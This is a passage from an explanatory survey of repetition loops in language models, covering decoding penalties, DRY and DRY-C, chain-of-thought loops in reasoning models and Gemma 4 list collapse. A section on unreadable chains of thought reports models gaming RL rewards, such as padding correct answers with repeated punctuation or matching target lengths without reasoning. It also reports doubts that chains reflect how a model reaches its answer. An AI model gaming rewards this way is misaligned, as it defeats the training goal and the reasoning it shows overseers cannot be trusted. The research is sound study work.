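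Subtracting 1 from a token's logit divides its odds by about 2.72 if the other logits stay the same. A presence penalty of 1 therefore lowers a repeating token from 95% (odds of 19 to 1) to 87.5% (about 7 to 1). Top-p sampling at 0.9 then admits a second candidate, so the loop can end. The same penalty lowers a token at 99% only to 97.3%, which leaves it as the only candidate. At this top-p setting, a penalty of 1 admits a second candidate only if the repeating token starts below 96.1%. Penalties of 2 and 3 raise that threshold to 98.5% and 99.45%. Because repetition keeps pushing the probability up, a penalty with a fixed maximum often only delays the point at which the repeating token becomes the only candidate.

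This calculation is optimistic because many of the competing tokens have usually appeared in the text too. Suppose the repeating token has a probability of 95%, other tokens already in the context share 4%, and unused tokens share 1%. A presence penalty of 1 lowers the logits of the first two groups equally, so only the unused tokens gain on the repeating token. Its probability falls only to 93.4%, so the model stays locked in the loop.

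A frequency penalty grows without limit if the program counts tokens over the whole text. At a setting of 0.5, ten copies of a passage reduce the logit of each of its tokens by at least 5, and 20 copies by at least 10. The loop eventually ends as long as the unused tokens keep some minimum share of the probability. But llama.cpp by default counts only the last 64 tokens. A token that occurs once in a 24-token passage can appear at most three times in that window, so its penalty stops growing at 1.5. Zhu, Hao and Wang, in *Penalty Decoding* (2023), proposed ignoring distant tokens because a suitable penalty strength is otherwise hard to find.

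Counting tokens over a long stretch of text also affects output that is not looping. When Chen and Wang applied a frequency penalty of only 0.1 over 4,096 tokens, the number of Llama-3.1-8B outputs that looped until they reached the length limit fell from 54 to 7, but the share of requested items the model produced also fell, from 66% to 43%.

### The multiplicative penalty

Many programs for running open models instead use a penalty that Keskar and colleagues introduced in 2019 with a model called CTRL. It divides or multiplies the logit of a token that has already appeared by a number $\theta$ above 1:

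$$u_i' = \begin{cases} u_i/\theta & \text{if } u_i \ge 0 \\ \theta u_i & \text{if } u_i < 0 \end{cases}$$

The second line is needed because dividing a negative number by $\theta$ would bring it closer to zero and make the token more probable. An early version in Hugging Face's library had this error.

The remaining problem is that the zero point of the logits is arbitrary (Hollows, 2026, *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*). In the earlier example, "She put the kettle on the", "stove" had a logit of 4 and "table" had 3. If "stove" has appeared before and $\theta$ is 1.3, the penalty lowers "stove" to 3.08, which is still ahead of "table". Adding 5 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities before the penalty, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But the penalty then lowers "stove" from 9 to 6.92, behind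 "table" at 8, so greedy decoding picks "table".

Hollows tested five models, adding 5 to all logits in one run and subtracting 5 in another. With a repetition penalty of $\theta = 1.3$, 58% to 96% of the tokens differed between the two runs, while with a presence penalty the texts were identical. Most of the difference comes from a few early changes, since two texts that have diverged rarely converge again. Even so, the same setting can be mild in one model and severe in another.

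The penalty also lowers the score of punctuation that a format requires, such as the brackets, commas and quotation marks repeated throughout JSON. When Hollows had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write data in JSON, a $\theta$ of 1.3 reduced the share of valid outputs from 97% to 23%, but a $\theta$ of 1.1, the default in Ollama, reduced it only to 95.5%. The penalty does similar damage to program code, which also requires repeated punctuation.

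Applying the penalty to the logarithms of the probabilities would make it independent of the zero point. It would then raise the probability of each already used token to the power $\theta$ before the probabilities are rescaled. However, 0.99 to the power 1.3 is 0.987, so the probabilities of tokens that dominate an established loop would hardly change. On six of seven models, Hollows found no value of $\theta$ up to 10 that suppressed repetition as much as the ordinary penalty does at 1.3.

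### Banning repeated sequences

A stricter method, the n-gram ban, prevents any sequence of $n$ tokens from occurring twice. If the last $n-1$ tokens followed by token $i$ already appear in the text, the program sets

$$u_i' = -\infty$$

With $n$ at 4, the ban stops a verbatim loop before it completes a second copy of any passage of four or more tokens. It also prevents a model from repeating a long name, a table heading or a mathematical expression. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Weidmann and colleagues found that the ban lowered Llama-3-70B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 92.1% to 81.2%.

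The table compares the methods. The last column gives the share of passages that Chen and Wang found still locked at a top-p of 0.9 in ten of their eleven models.

| Method | Amount subtracted from the repeating token's logit | Limited? | Still locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence penalty of 1 | 1 | Yes | 77–100% |
| Frequency penalty of 0.5, last 64 tokens | At most 32 | Yes | 56–99% |
| Frequency penalty, whole text | At least $\alpha_f n$ after $n$ copies | No | 0% |
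| Multiplicative penalty of 1.1, last 64 tokens | $u(1-1/\theta)$ if $u$ is positive, $-u(\theta-1)$ if negative | Yes, if the logits are | 31–99% |
| Ban on repeated n-grams | Infinite | No | Not measured |

The eleventh model, Gemma-2-2B, was much easier to free. The three limited penalties left 19%, 15% and 7% of its passages locked.

### How DRY works

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann proposed a different approach in 2024, called DRY for "Don't Repeat Yourself". It penalizes a token only if the token would continue a sequence that is already in the text, regardless of how often the token has appeared. Several programs for running open models, including llama.cpp, now offer it.

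Before each choice, DRY compares the end of the context with everything earlier in its search range. Where it finds a match, it notes the token that came next on the earlier occasion. If the longest match before that token has a length of $M$, DRY changes the token's logit to

$$u_i' = u_i - \lambda b^{M-a} \quad \text{if } M \ge a$$

and leaves it alone if the match is shorter than $a$. The usual settings are 0.8 for $\lambda$, 1.75 for $b$ and 2 for $a$.

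Suppose the text reads "the gate was shut and the gate was", and treat each word as one token. The last three words match the first three, and "shut" came next the first time, so DRY subtracts $0.8 \times 1.75 = 1.4$ from the logit of "shut". If the model writes "shut" anyway, the match is four tokens long and DRY subtracts 2.45 from the logit of the next word, "and". The penalty grows by 75% with each further matching token, reaching about 40 for a match of nine tokens. A penalty above 37.6 would have broken every lock that Chen and Wang measured.

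Without an exception for them, DRY would also penalize speaker names in a dialogue, table borders and other text that ought to repeat. It therefore has sequence breakers, which by default are the newline, colon, quotation mark and asterisk. A match cannot extend back past a breaker, and DRY never penalizes the breakers themselves. Weidmann and colleagues had Qwen 2.5-7B write tables and dialogue, and measured how often DRY lowered the score of a token that the format required. This happened at 1.2% of steps with breakers and 28.4% without them.

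The main experiment used three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. DRY reduced the share of tokens that extended a repeat of an earlier sequence of at least four tokens from 12.4% to 6.5%, a reduction of 47%. A multiplicative penalty reduced it to 8.3%. The researchers also tried penalizing random tokens as often as DRY intervened, which left the share at 12.1%, so the benefit came from targeting tokens that would extend a repeat. When human raters compared pairs of outputs for how well they avoided loops, they preferred DRY in 48% of cases and no penalty in 7%.

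These results provide little evidence about locks. The main experiment sampled from the full vocabulary at a temperature of 1 and stopped after 256 tokens, and no position can lock under those settings. DRY did nearly as well with a different temperature and top-p setting, but the measure was the same one, which counts short repeats along with endless loops.

### Why short lines escape DRY

Chen and Wang noticed that the breakers put a ceiling on the penalty. Consider a model that keeps writing the line "We all walk home again", again with one token per word and a newline at the end:

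| Next token | Matching tokens since the last breaker | Amount subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| We | 0 | 0 |
| all | 1 | 0 |
| walk | 2 | 0.8 |
| home | 3 | 1.4 |
| again | 4 | 2.45 |
| (newline) | Exempt | 0 |

The count starts again on every line, so the deductions are the same after 200 copies as after two. In general, if the longest stretch without a breaker has $g$ tokens, the penalty cannot exceed

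$$D_g = \lambda b^{g-1-a}$$

when $g$ is greater than $a$, and is zero otherwise. The ceiling is 2.45 for a stretch of five tokens, 4.29 for six, 7.50 for seven and 13.1 for eight. On short structured lines, DRY is thus another limited penalty. With top-p at 0.9, a deduction of 2.45 cannot open a lock once the repeating token's probability is above about 99.05%.

To test the effect of the breakers separately from the content, Chen and Wang took the openings of 40 sentences for each of the eleven models and inserted a colon at regular intervals. Of the passages that locked under top-p alone, 61% stayed locked with DRY on when there was a colon after every six tokens, but only one of 415 (0.2%) did when there was a colon after every eight. When they inserted semicolons, which are not breakers, no passage stayed locked with DRY on.

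The same boundary appeared when models wrote freely. In 1,780 outputs from three models, there were 233 loops without DRY and 109 with it. DRY eliminated every loop that had no breaker or had a stretch of at least eight tokens between breakers. The number of loops with shorter stretches hardly changed, from 110 to 109, and the number with stretches of five tokens or fewer rose from 70 to 83. Chen and Wang suggest that a model steered away from one loop can fall into another with shorter lines.

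This gap in DRY matters because loops are most common in structured text. With the recommended settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of structured outputs and in none of its prose, while Llama-3.1-8B looped in 16% of structured outputs and 7% of prose. Removing the sequence breakers stopped the loops in both models, but the share of valid JSON fell from 31% to 18% for Qwen and from 27% to 11% for Llama.

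### Counting the repetitions

Chen and Wang's repair keeps the breakers and adds a penalty that depends on the number of repetitions. For each candidate token, the program counts how many times it has already followed the same 24 tokens that now end the context. It ignores breakers while counting and can penalize them too. If the count $c$ is at least 2, the deduction is

$$0.8 \times 3^{c-2}$$

This comes to 0.8 for two earlier occurrences, 7.2 for four and about 65 for six. The program subtracts this amount or DRY's own penalty, whichever is larger. The count covers only the last 4,096 tokens, so the penalty still has a maximum, but for passages of ordinary length that maximum is far higher than needed to break any lock.

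They tested the combination, which they call DRY-C, on 1,800 structured outputs from five models. They also tested the count without DRY's penalty for long matches.

| Settings | Outputs with a loop | Loops that reached the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings | 348 | 319 |
| With DRY | 167 | 150 |
| With DRY-C | 34 | 0 |
| With the count alone | 92 | 1 |

With DRY-C, loops still began, but in the two models examined most closely they ended after a median of five or six repetitions. The share of requested items that the models produced was within 2.3 percentage points of the share they produced with DRY.

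Some of the remaining repetition was no longer verbatim. For Qwen3-4B, the share of outputs that had no exact loop but in which more than half the lines nearly duplicated earlier ones rose from 8.9% to 12.2%. Both penalties depend on exact matches, so they can miss a soft loop such as Gemma 4's list of constellations. Weidmann and colleagues also state that DRY does not address repeated meaning.

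### What DRY costs

DRY interferes with copying that a user wants. When Chen and Wang gave two models tasks such as writing a sentence eight times, DRY reduced the success rate from above 90% to about 10%. In another test, each record in a table or data file had to include the same note. The models added extra spaces to later copies, which broke the match with the earlier text but made the copies wrong.

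Mathematical reasoning suffers as well, because a derivation repeats the same expressions from line to line. Chen and Wang measured accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems:

| Model and test | Recommended settings | With DRY | With DRY-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4% | 91.9% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0% | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.4% | 78.3% | 78.3% |
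| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50.2% | 38.8% | 39.4% |

DRY thus lowered scores by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. Some of the additional failures were copying errors, as when Qwen correctly derived $(a+5)(b+2)$ but gave $(a+5)(a+2)$ as its answer. In many others, the model ran out of tokens before finishing. The count alone stayed within one point of the recommended settings on all four tests, since it does not act until a sequence of 24 tokens has recurred. It also recovered about half of the copying ability that DRY had removed. In structured text, though, its share of requested items produced was 4 to 7 points lower than DRY's on four of the five models. Chen and Wang therefore recommend DRY-C for lists and the count alone for reasoning and copying.

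Weidmann and colleagues had found no such loss. Llama-3-70B scored 92.0% on GSM8K with DRY and 92.1% without it, and they concluded that DRY is safe to leave on by default in general-purpose chat. They limited DRY's search to the last 1,024 tokens, while Chen and Wang used 4,096. The shorter range explains at most part of the disagreement, because Qwen3-4B still lost 9.2 points on MATH-500 with the 1,024-token limit. Model size may explain more, but neither group tested a large model on the harder problems. The evidence is against using DRY by default for small models that have to reason at length.

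## Reasoning models that circle in their chain of thought

Severe loops returned in long mathematical reasoning, the kind of work that repetition penalties damage most. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before they give an answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues found that every open reasoning model they tested sometimes got stuck repeating the same text in its chain of thought. Most developers therefore tell users to keep the temperature fairly high.

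### Why the loops came back

Instruction tuning made loops rarer as long as its examples contained little repetition. Chains of thought contain a lot of repetition because models keep backtracking, restating and checking as they reason. Pipis and colleagues call these steps cyclic actions because they take the reasoning back to an earlier point. A model that takes them too often keeps returning to the same point, and self-reinforcement can then turn the repetition into a loop.

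Comparing related models supports this. Instruction-tuned versions of Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's math-focused Qwen2.5 hardly looped, while reasoning models from the same families looped heavily. Two other instruction-tuned models did loop, but less than their reasoning counterparts. The researchers used a looser definition of a loop for the instruction-tuned models, which would tend to count more loops, but these models also write shorter answers and so have less room to loop. Lazaridis and colleagues also found that loops in Gemma 4 arise mainly during thinking.

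Many small reasoning models also learn by distillation, in which a large "teacher" model writes chains of thought and a smaller "student" trains to predict them. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would loop exactly as often, so a student that loops far more must have learned something incorrectly.

### Loops on competition problems

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. Each model answered every problem 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with up to 30,000 tokens per answer and no repetition penalty. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

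The rule is strict because a looser one counts harmless repetition as looping. When the researchers tried a threshold of a 10-token sequence appearing 10 times, the share of loops for QwQ-32B rose from 4% to 49%, but nearly all the additional cases they inspected were harmless, such as a long expression repeated throughout a derivation.

| Model | Answers that looped at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
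| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, teacher of both OpenThinker3 models | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Within each family, the smaller models looped more, and OpenThinker3-1.5B looped more than seven times as often as its teacher. Both patterns also appeared on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions.

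Problem difficulty also affected how often models looped. The researchers ranked the problems by how often a model solved them at a temperature of 0.8, then compared the 20 hardest with the 20 easiest at temperature 0. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its answers to the hard problems and 13% of its answers to the easy ones. Only the two Phi-4 models looped more on the easy problems. They often found the answer and then looped while announcing it, with lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text", so this happened more often on problems they could solve.

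### When the right step is hard to learn

The gap between student and teacher suggests that loops come from errors in learning. Pipis and colleagues propose two ways this could happen.

Suppose there are $n$ kinds of problem, all equally common, and each has its own correct next step. The teacher takes the correct step with probability $1-p$ and restates a known fact with probability $p$. The student cannot tell the kinds apart, so it has to use the same probabilities for all of them. Its average training loss is

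$$\ell = -p \log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q_i$$

where $q_0$ is the probability it gives to restating the fact and $q_i$ the probability it gives to step $i$. The loss is lowest when

$$q_0 = p \quad \text{and} \quad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

The student thus learns the easy action correctly but has to divide the rest of the probability among all the steps it confuses. With $p$ at 0.3, this gives:

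| Steps the student cannot tell apart | Restating the fact | Each other step | Greedy decoding picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | The correct step |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | One of the two steps |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.23 | Restating the fact |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.14 | Restating the fact |

With three or more steps, the student chooses the easy action, even though the teacher chose the correct step more than twice as often. Restating a fact changes nothing, so the student has the same options again and makes the same choice. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion.

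The researchers tested the idea on a small artificial map. A starting point leads to a junction, where five paths split off toward different endpoints, one of which is the goal. The paths don't branch again, so following one is easy. Picking the right path at the junction is hard because the model must work out from a list of connections where each path ends. They trained a transformer with 85 million parameters on walks that moved toward the goal 70% of the time and jumped back to the start 30% of the time.

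When paths were four steps long, the trained model often alternated between the start and the junction under greedy decoding. It reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, compared with 20% for picking a path at random. With two-step paths, the right choice was easier to learn and the looping disappeared.

One of OpenThinker3-1.5B's AIME answers looks similar. The problem sorts twelve letters into two-letter words and asks for the probability that the last word contains G. The model counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept restating that the letters in each word are in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the text just before the final loop and let the model's teacher, QwQ-32B, continue. It avoided the loop in all five greedy attempts. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of QwQ-32B's contained a useful insight, compared with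 one of OpenThinker3-1.5B's. This fits the explanation, but it is much weaker evidence than the map because the researchers could not list all the steps open to a real model at that point.

### Small errors that last

The second explanation does not require a hard choice. Pipis and colleagues used the same map but changed the training walks. Each walk now followed a random one of the five paths to its end and returned to the start if that path was wrong. A model that learned these walks perfectly would give each path a 20% probability at every visit to the junction.

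The trained model's errors were small, at around five percentage points. However, a path that it slightly favored at one visit usually remained the favorite at the next, and greedy decoding always picks the favorite, however small its lead. On average, the model took its most-visited path 11.84 times, and it reached the goal in only 44.43% of cases.

The errors last even when the model can't be copying its own earlier choice. Its top choice was the same at consecutive visits in 80% of cases, which copying could explain. But its second choice was also the same in 60% of cases, and the model can't copy that one because greedy decoding never takes it, so it never enters the context.

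When the two problems combine, a model can come to prefer an option because that option has already failed. In a version with ten paths, the training walks took the correct path half the time and each of four wrong paths an eighth of the time. A student that cannot tell the paths apart can still recognize the wrong path it has just tried, and it learns to give that path the 12.5% probability such a path had in training. It has to spread the remaining 87.5% over the other nine paths, or 9.7% each, so greedy decoding takes the failed path again. In the experiment, the model went down one path an average of 16.89 times and solved 15% of cases.

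On a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B repeatedly made the same error about the sum of the digits, noticed the contradiction and started again. When QwQ-32B took over at the first contradiction, it solved the problem in all five greedy attempts. When it took over later, after OpenThinker3-1.5B had filled the context with repetition, it looped every time, so evidently a weaker model's repetition can make a stronger one loop too.

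The researchers also used the map to study self-reinforcement, replacing one training walk in a thousand with an endless loop between the start and the junction. The model behaved almost normally at first, but once it began to loop, its probability of jumping back to the start rose toward 100%. Without the added loops, the probability did not rise. A tiny amount of extreme repetition in the training data may therefore be enough to make loops hard to leave. After Taehyun Kim noticed that the training code had mishandled padding, Pipis and colleagues retrained all these small models and revised the figures, but the main conclusions held.

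### Why temperature helps without curing

The student in the earlier example gives 30% to restating a fact and 23.3% to each of three steps, one correct and two wrong. If every action is a single token, the chance of restating is 100% under greedy decoding, 54% at a temperature of 0.2 and 30% at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature lets the student leave the loop, but it never makes the correct step more likely than either wrong one, because the student hasn't learned to tell them apart.

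The experiments show the same limit. Pipis and colleagues trained a model on a version of the first map, using walks that sometimes tried a wrong path so that the model could learn to recover. At a temperature of 1, it reached the goal 72.25% of the time, up from almost never under greedy decoding, but it took an average of 67.4 steps where a perfect student would need 24.6. On the second map, where the errors were small, sampling almost completely fixed the problem. The model succeeded about 99% of the time, in 29.56 steps compared with the teacher's 29.92.

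Real models seem closer to the first case. At high temperatures the OpenThinker3 models mostly stopped looping, but their answers were still considerably longer than QwQ-32B's. Sampling also stops helping once a loop is established.

The researchers suggest correcting the errors in training instead, for example by adding short hints at the points in a teacher's chain that the student finds hard to predict. On the second map, they made the training walks 10 percentage points less likely to take any path they had already tried. The model then never repeated a path under greedy decoding and always reached the goal. Nobody knows yet whether chains of thought written on this principle would help a real model as much.

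### Number loops and statement loops

*Circular Reasoning*, by Duan, Pang and colleagues, introduces LoopBench, a test meant to put more strain on a model than AIME problems, which have short answers. GPT-5 wrote its 700 problems, 100 for each of seven tasks. Three tasks are arithmetic: square roots, long division and Newton's method for finding roots, each to hundreds of decimal places. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, route planning and logical paradoxes. The instructions require the model to write out every step.

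Duan and colleagues found number loops, in which the model repeats a digit or group of digits for more than 500 tokens, and statement loops, in which it repeats whole sentences. The table gives the share of answers with each kind. The open models ran at temperature 0.6 with a repetition penalty of 1.1, and the last four used their providers' default settings.

| Model | Number loops | Statement loops | Total |
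|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, not a reasoning model | 19.0% | 0.8% | 19.8% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6, thinking | 15.0% | 1.1% | 16.1% |
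| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 11.0% | 1.3% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

Statement loops occur mostly in reasoning models, while number loops are common in every type of open model. The closed models did better, but the comparison is rough because the settings differed, and these models are from 2025.

The count of number loops may also include correct answers. Duan and colleagues set the limit at 500 tokens because no problem was supposed to require more than 500 digits, but one of their published examples asks for 700 decimals of the square root of 99,980,001. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros and would count as a loop in a model that writes one digit per token. If many problems are like this, the number-loop rates are too high.

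More random sampling reduced statement loops more reliably than number loops. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, statement loops fell from 61.4% at a temperature of 0.1 to 3.9% at a temperature of 1, while number loops fell from 30.6% to 14.9%. In Phi-4-reasoning, number loops rose from 19.7% to 38.9%. The researchers loosened top-k along with the temperature, so temperature alone does not account for these changes.

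### Does size matter?

Duan and colleagues report no significant correlation between looping and either model size or distillation. They cite DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small distilled model that looped on only 15.4% of the problems. By contrast, Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less and that distilled models loop more than the models they were trained to imitate.

Much of the conflict between the studies disappears when statement loops and number loops are counted separately. In the three Qwen3 models, statement loops became rarer with size while number loops became more common, so the totals hardly changed. Larger models may be more likely to keep writing digits for as long as the instructions require, though Duan and colleagues did not test this. The AIME study gave models few opportunities to produce number loops. In the distilled Qwen models, the only family that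 both groups tested at several sizes, looping declined with size in both studies.

The studies also used different settings. Pipis and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped in 49% of its answers to AIME problems at a temperature of 0, while Duan and colleagues found loops in 16.7% at 0.1. Only Duan and colleagues used a repetition penalty, which probably explains part of this gap. The penalty may also have hidden differences between large and small models, since most of the AIME rates fell to between 0% and 10%, or at most three loops in 30 problems.

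On distillation, Pipis and colleagues compared students with their own teacher, while Duan and colleagues compared distilled models with other models in general. A student can loop more than its teacher and still loop less than an unrelated model of the same size. The evidence therefore suggests that larger models repeat sentences less, at least within a family, but it doesn't settle whether they repeat digits less.

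### Circling in meaning before circling in words

Duan and colleagues also measured what changes inside two models, mainly DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, when a loop begins. One measure was entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and zero when it puts all of it on one. Entropy went up and down constantly in normal reasoning, but fell almost to zero at the first repeated token. The lists of numbers that the model computed for the same token also became nearly identical from one repetition to the next, so each pass through the loop nearly repeated the computation of the last.

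The model's chain of thought starts to circle well before it repeats any text verbatim. The researchers averaged the model's last-layer activations over each sentence and grouped the sentences into 200 clusters of similar meaning. The chain cycled through the same few clusters in different words, with sentences such as "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, but that's not helpful," before it fell into a verbatim loop.

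Words such as "But" and "Wait" were unusually frequent just before a loop and received an unusually large share of the model's attention. Duan and colleagues conclude that these words cause the loops, but their comparison of 50 looping and 50 normal answers cannot establish this. A model that is stuck on a problem would produce more of these words even if they didn't cause loops.

For practical purposes a warning sign does not have to be a cause. The researchers trained a simple classifier to give each sentence $i$ a score $x_i$, which is positive when the model's internal numbers resemble those of a loop. They then kept a running total:

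$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

Here $r$ is the average score in normal reasoning. One suspicious sentence raises the total only briefly, but several in a row keep raising it. The alarm goes off when the total stays above a threshold for three to five consecutive sentences.

Across eight models, the alarm went off before 64% to 76% of statement loops, on average 37 to 51 sentences ahead, or roughly 1,300 to 1,900 tokens. It also went off in 24% to 34% of normal answers. That false alarm rate is acceptable in a test where half the answers loop, but in ordinary use, where perhaps one answer in 100 loops, about 97% of the alarms would be false.

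False alarms would matter less if the response to them were mild. Duan and colleagues inserted a sentence telling the model to conclude and give its answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B finished its chain of thought within 4,000 tokens in 88% of cases when they inserted the sentence at the early warning, compared with 80% when they waited for the text to repeat. They did not report whether the answers were correct.

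### Training loops away in newer models

Developers have since tried to remove loops during training. Liquid AI, a company that makes small models for phones and laptops, measured looping after each stage of training in *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*. The model looped on 15.74% of test prompts after the stage that follows pretraining and on 14.98% after training on example answers. Training on pairs of better and worse answers lowered the rate to 4.32%, and reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can verify lowered it to 0.36%.

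These are the company's own figures. Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is Phi-4-reasoning with a little more reinforcement learning, and Pipis and colleagues found that the two looped about equally often. They argue that such training can preserve looping, because a model that learns from the best of its own attempts is in effect the student of a better version of itself.

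In July 2026, Liquid AI described a more targeted method in *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*. The method finds the token that starts a loop and trains the model to prefer sensible alternatives at that position, leaving its other probabilities mostly unchanged. On difficult math and coding prompts, this reduced the looping rate of an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B from 10.2% to 1.4%, and the company reports that test scores rose as a result.

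A narrow change of this kind has an advantage over suppressing repetition in general. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) identified components of Qwen models' internal activity that jump when an endless loop begins and stay high while it lasts. Adjusting these components changed how much the models repeated. Harmless repetition involved the same components, which the researchers had not expected. They decided against training the models to suppress them because this could also have damaged repetition that a text needs.

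### Chains of thought that become unreadable

A chain of thought can also degenerate without looping. Some of DeepSeek-R1's chains contain strange language, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 has used words such as "marinade" and "watchers" where they make no apparent sense. Reinforcement learning may allow this because it usually rewards the final answer regardless of the reasoning before it. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist William Merrill notes that nothing guarantees that a chain of thought is meaningful. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning models, doubts that reinforcement learning encourages chains that reflect how a model reaches its answer.

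*Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* was a late-2025 project to produce unreadable chains of thought. The researchers gave two small distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 further reinforcement learning on math problems under varying training pressures. The most effective pressure was a high temperature during training. At a temperature of 1.5, with a small extra reward for unpredictable text, the 1.5-billion-parameter model inserted more and more stray words, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", while its accuracy held steady or improved. The same words appeared in separate training runs. At a temperature of 1.3, or without the extra reward, the chains stayed almost normal, although in a longer run on other problems, high temperature alone was enough to produce the effect.

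The stray words did not seem to contribute anything. The steps that led to the answer remained readable between them, so the model had apparently learned to ignore them. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for departing from its original behavior, it often solved the problem in clear language and then added hundreds of repeated punctuation marks, which earned the reward without putting the answer at risk. Training can therefore create a loop as well as remove one.

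When the researchers set a target of 50 tokens, hoping to make the model compress its reasoning into a private shorthand, it mostly stopped calculating and learned to produce answers of exactly that length. Gentler pressure to be brief left the chains of thought generally readable, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%.

A reader of the project's report described the opposite pressure. While training Qwen3-4B to forecast events, he noticed its chains of thought getting shorter, so he penalized the model when their length strayed too far from 1,000 tokens. It began to write lines such as "market sometimes react on delays when questioned as it's something mobile generally expect". A higher target length produced complete nonsense, and a higher temperature made this happen sooner. He had deleted his logs, so this is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a model with nothing useful to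 add may fill a required length with incoherent text.

All these experiments used small models and some unrealistic training conditions. Another reader expected that with longer training, models would start to use such gibberish in their reasoning simply because it is already there. The researchers found no sign of this but thought it possible in longer runs.

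## Gemma 4 and Gemini: collapsing lists and repeated self-reproach

A simple request for a long list can also send Google's Gemma 4 models into a loop. The constellation list that ends with 41 entries of "Volans" came from a prompt that asked only for the 88 Latin names in alphabetical order. Lazaridis and colleagues used such lists to test whether editing a few parts of a model could stop its loops without retraining. A year earlier, Google's Gemini models had attracted attention for repeatedly insulting themselves while trying to fix computer code.

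### Which lists collapse

The researchers tested four Gemma 4 models, called E2B, E4B, 26B and 31B from smallest to largest. The eight prompts asked the models to list the constellations, the noble gases, the EU member states, the U.S. presidents, the Marvel films, the 151 original Pokémon, and the episodes of two TV series, *Firefly* and *The Wire*. Each model answered every prompt eight times with thinking on and eight times with it off, using up to 1,536 tokens each time. Each of the eight runs had a fixed seed, a number that determines the random draws, so that others could reproduce the results.

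All the loops came from three of the prompts. The table gives the number of looping answers out of eight, first with thinking off and then on.

| Model | Constellations | *Firefly* | *The Wire* |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 7, 5 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| E4B | 1, 2 | 7, 4 | 0, 0 |
| 26B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 5 |
| 31B | 0, 5 | 1, 3 | 0, 5 |

Both small models had the worst rate, seven in eight. Uncertain knowledge probably matters more than length, since no model looped on the 151 Pokémon in this test. The *Firefly* lists often collapsed into one episode title, "The Message", and the lists for *The Wire* into "The Detail".

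The researchers wrote a detector to count two kinds of loops. It reports a tight loop if an answer ends with the same 5 to 40 tokens repeated at least three times. It reports a soft loop if at least four lines in a row are identical apart from list numbers, capitalization and spacing, so "48. Volans" and "49. Volans" count as the same line.

They then had people label 81 outputs without seeing the detector's results. The reviewers judged 44 outputs repetitive. The detector flagged 41, including 36 of those 44. Its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 87.8%, and its recall, the share of repetitive outputs it found, was 81.8%. The eight repetitive outputs it missed either repeated blocks longer than 40 tokens or changed the repeated text slightly each time. The reviewers initially disagreed on 12 of the 81 outputs. The researchers deliberately mixed flagged and unflagged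 outputs in this sample, so the detector's precision in ordinary use could be quite different.

### Finding neurons to edit

For each model, the researchers recorded one looping answer. They switched off the attention or feed-forward part of each layer in turn and measured how the probability of the repeating token changed. In the three models without experts, they then scored every neuron in the promising layers:

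$$\Delta_n = -\sum_p a_n(p)\,\frac{\partial \log P(t \mid x_{\le p})}{\partial a_n(p)}$$

Here $a_n(p)$ is the activity of neuron $n$ at position $p$, and $t$ is the repeating token. The derivative measures how much the token's log probability would rise if the neuron were slightly more active. The score estimates how much that log probability would change if the neuron were switched off, so a negative score means the neuron promotes the loop.

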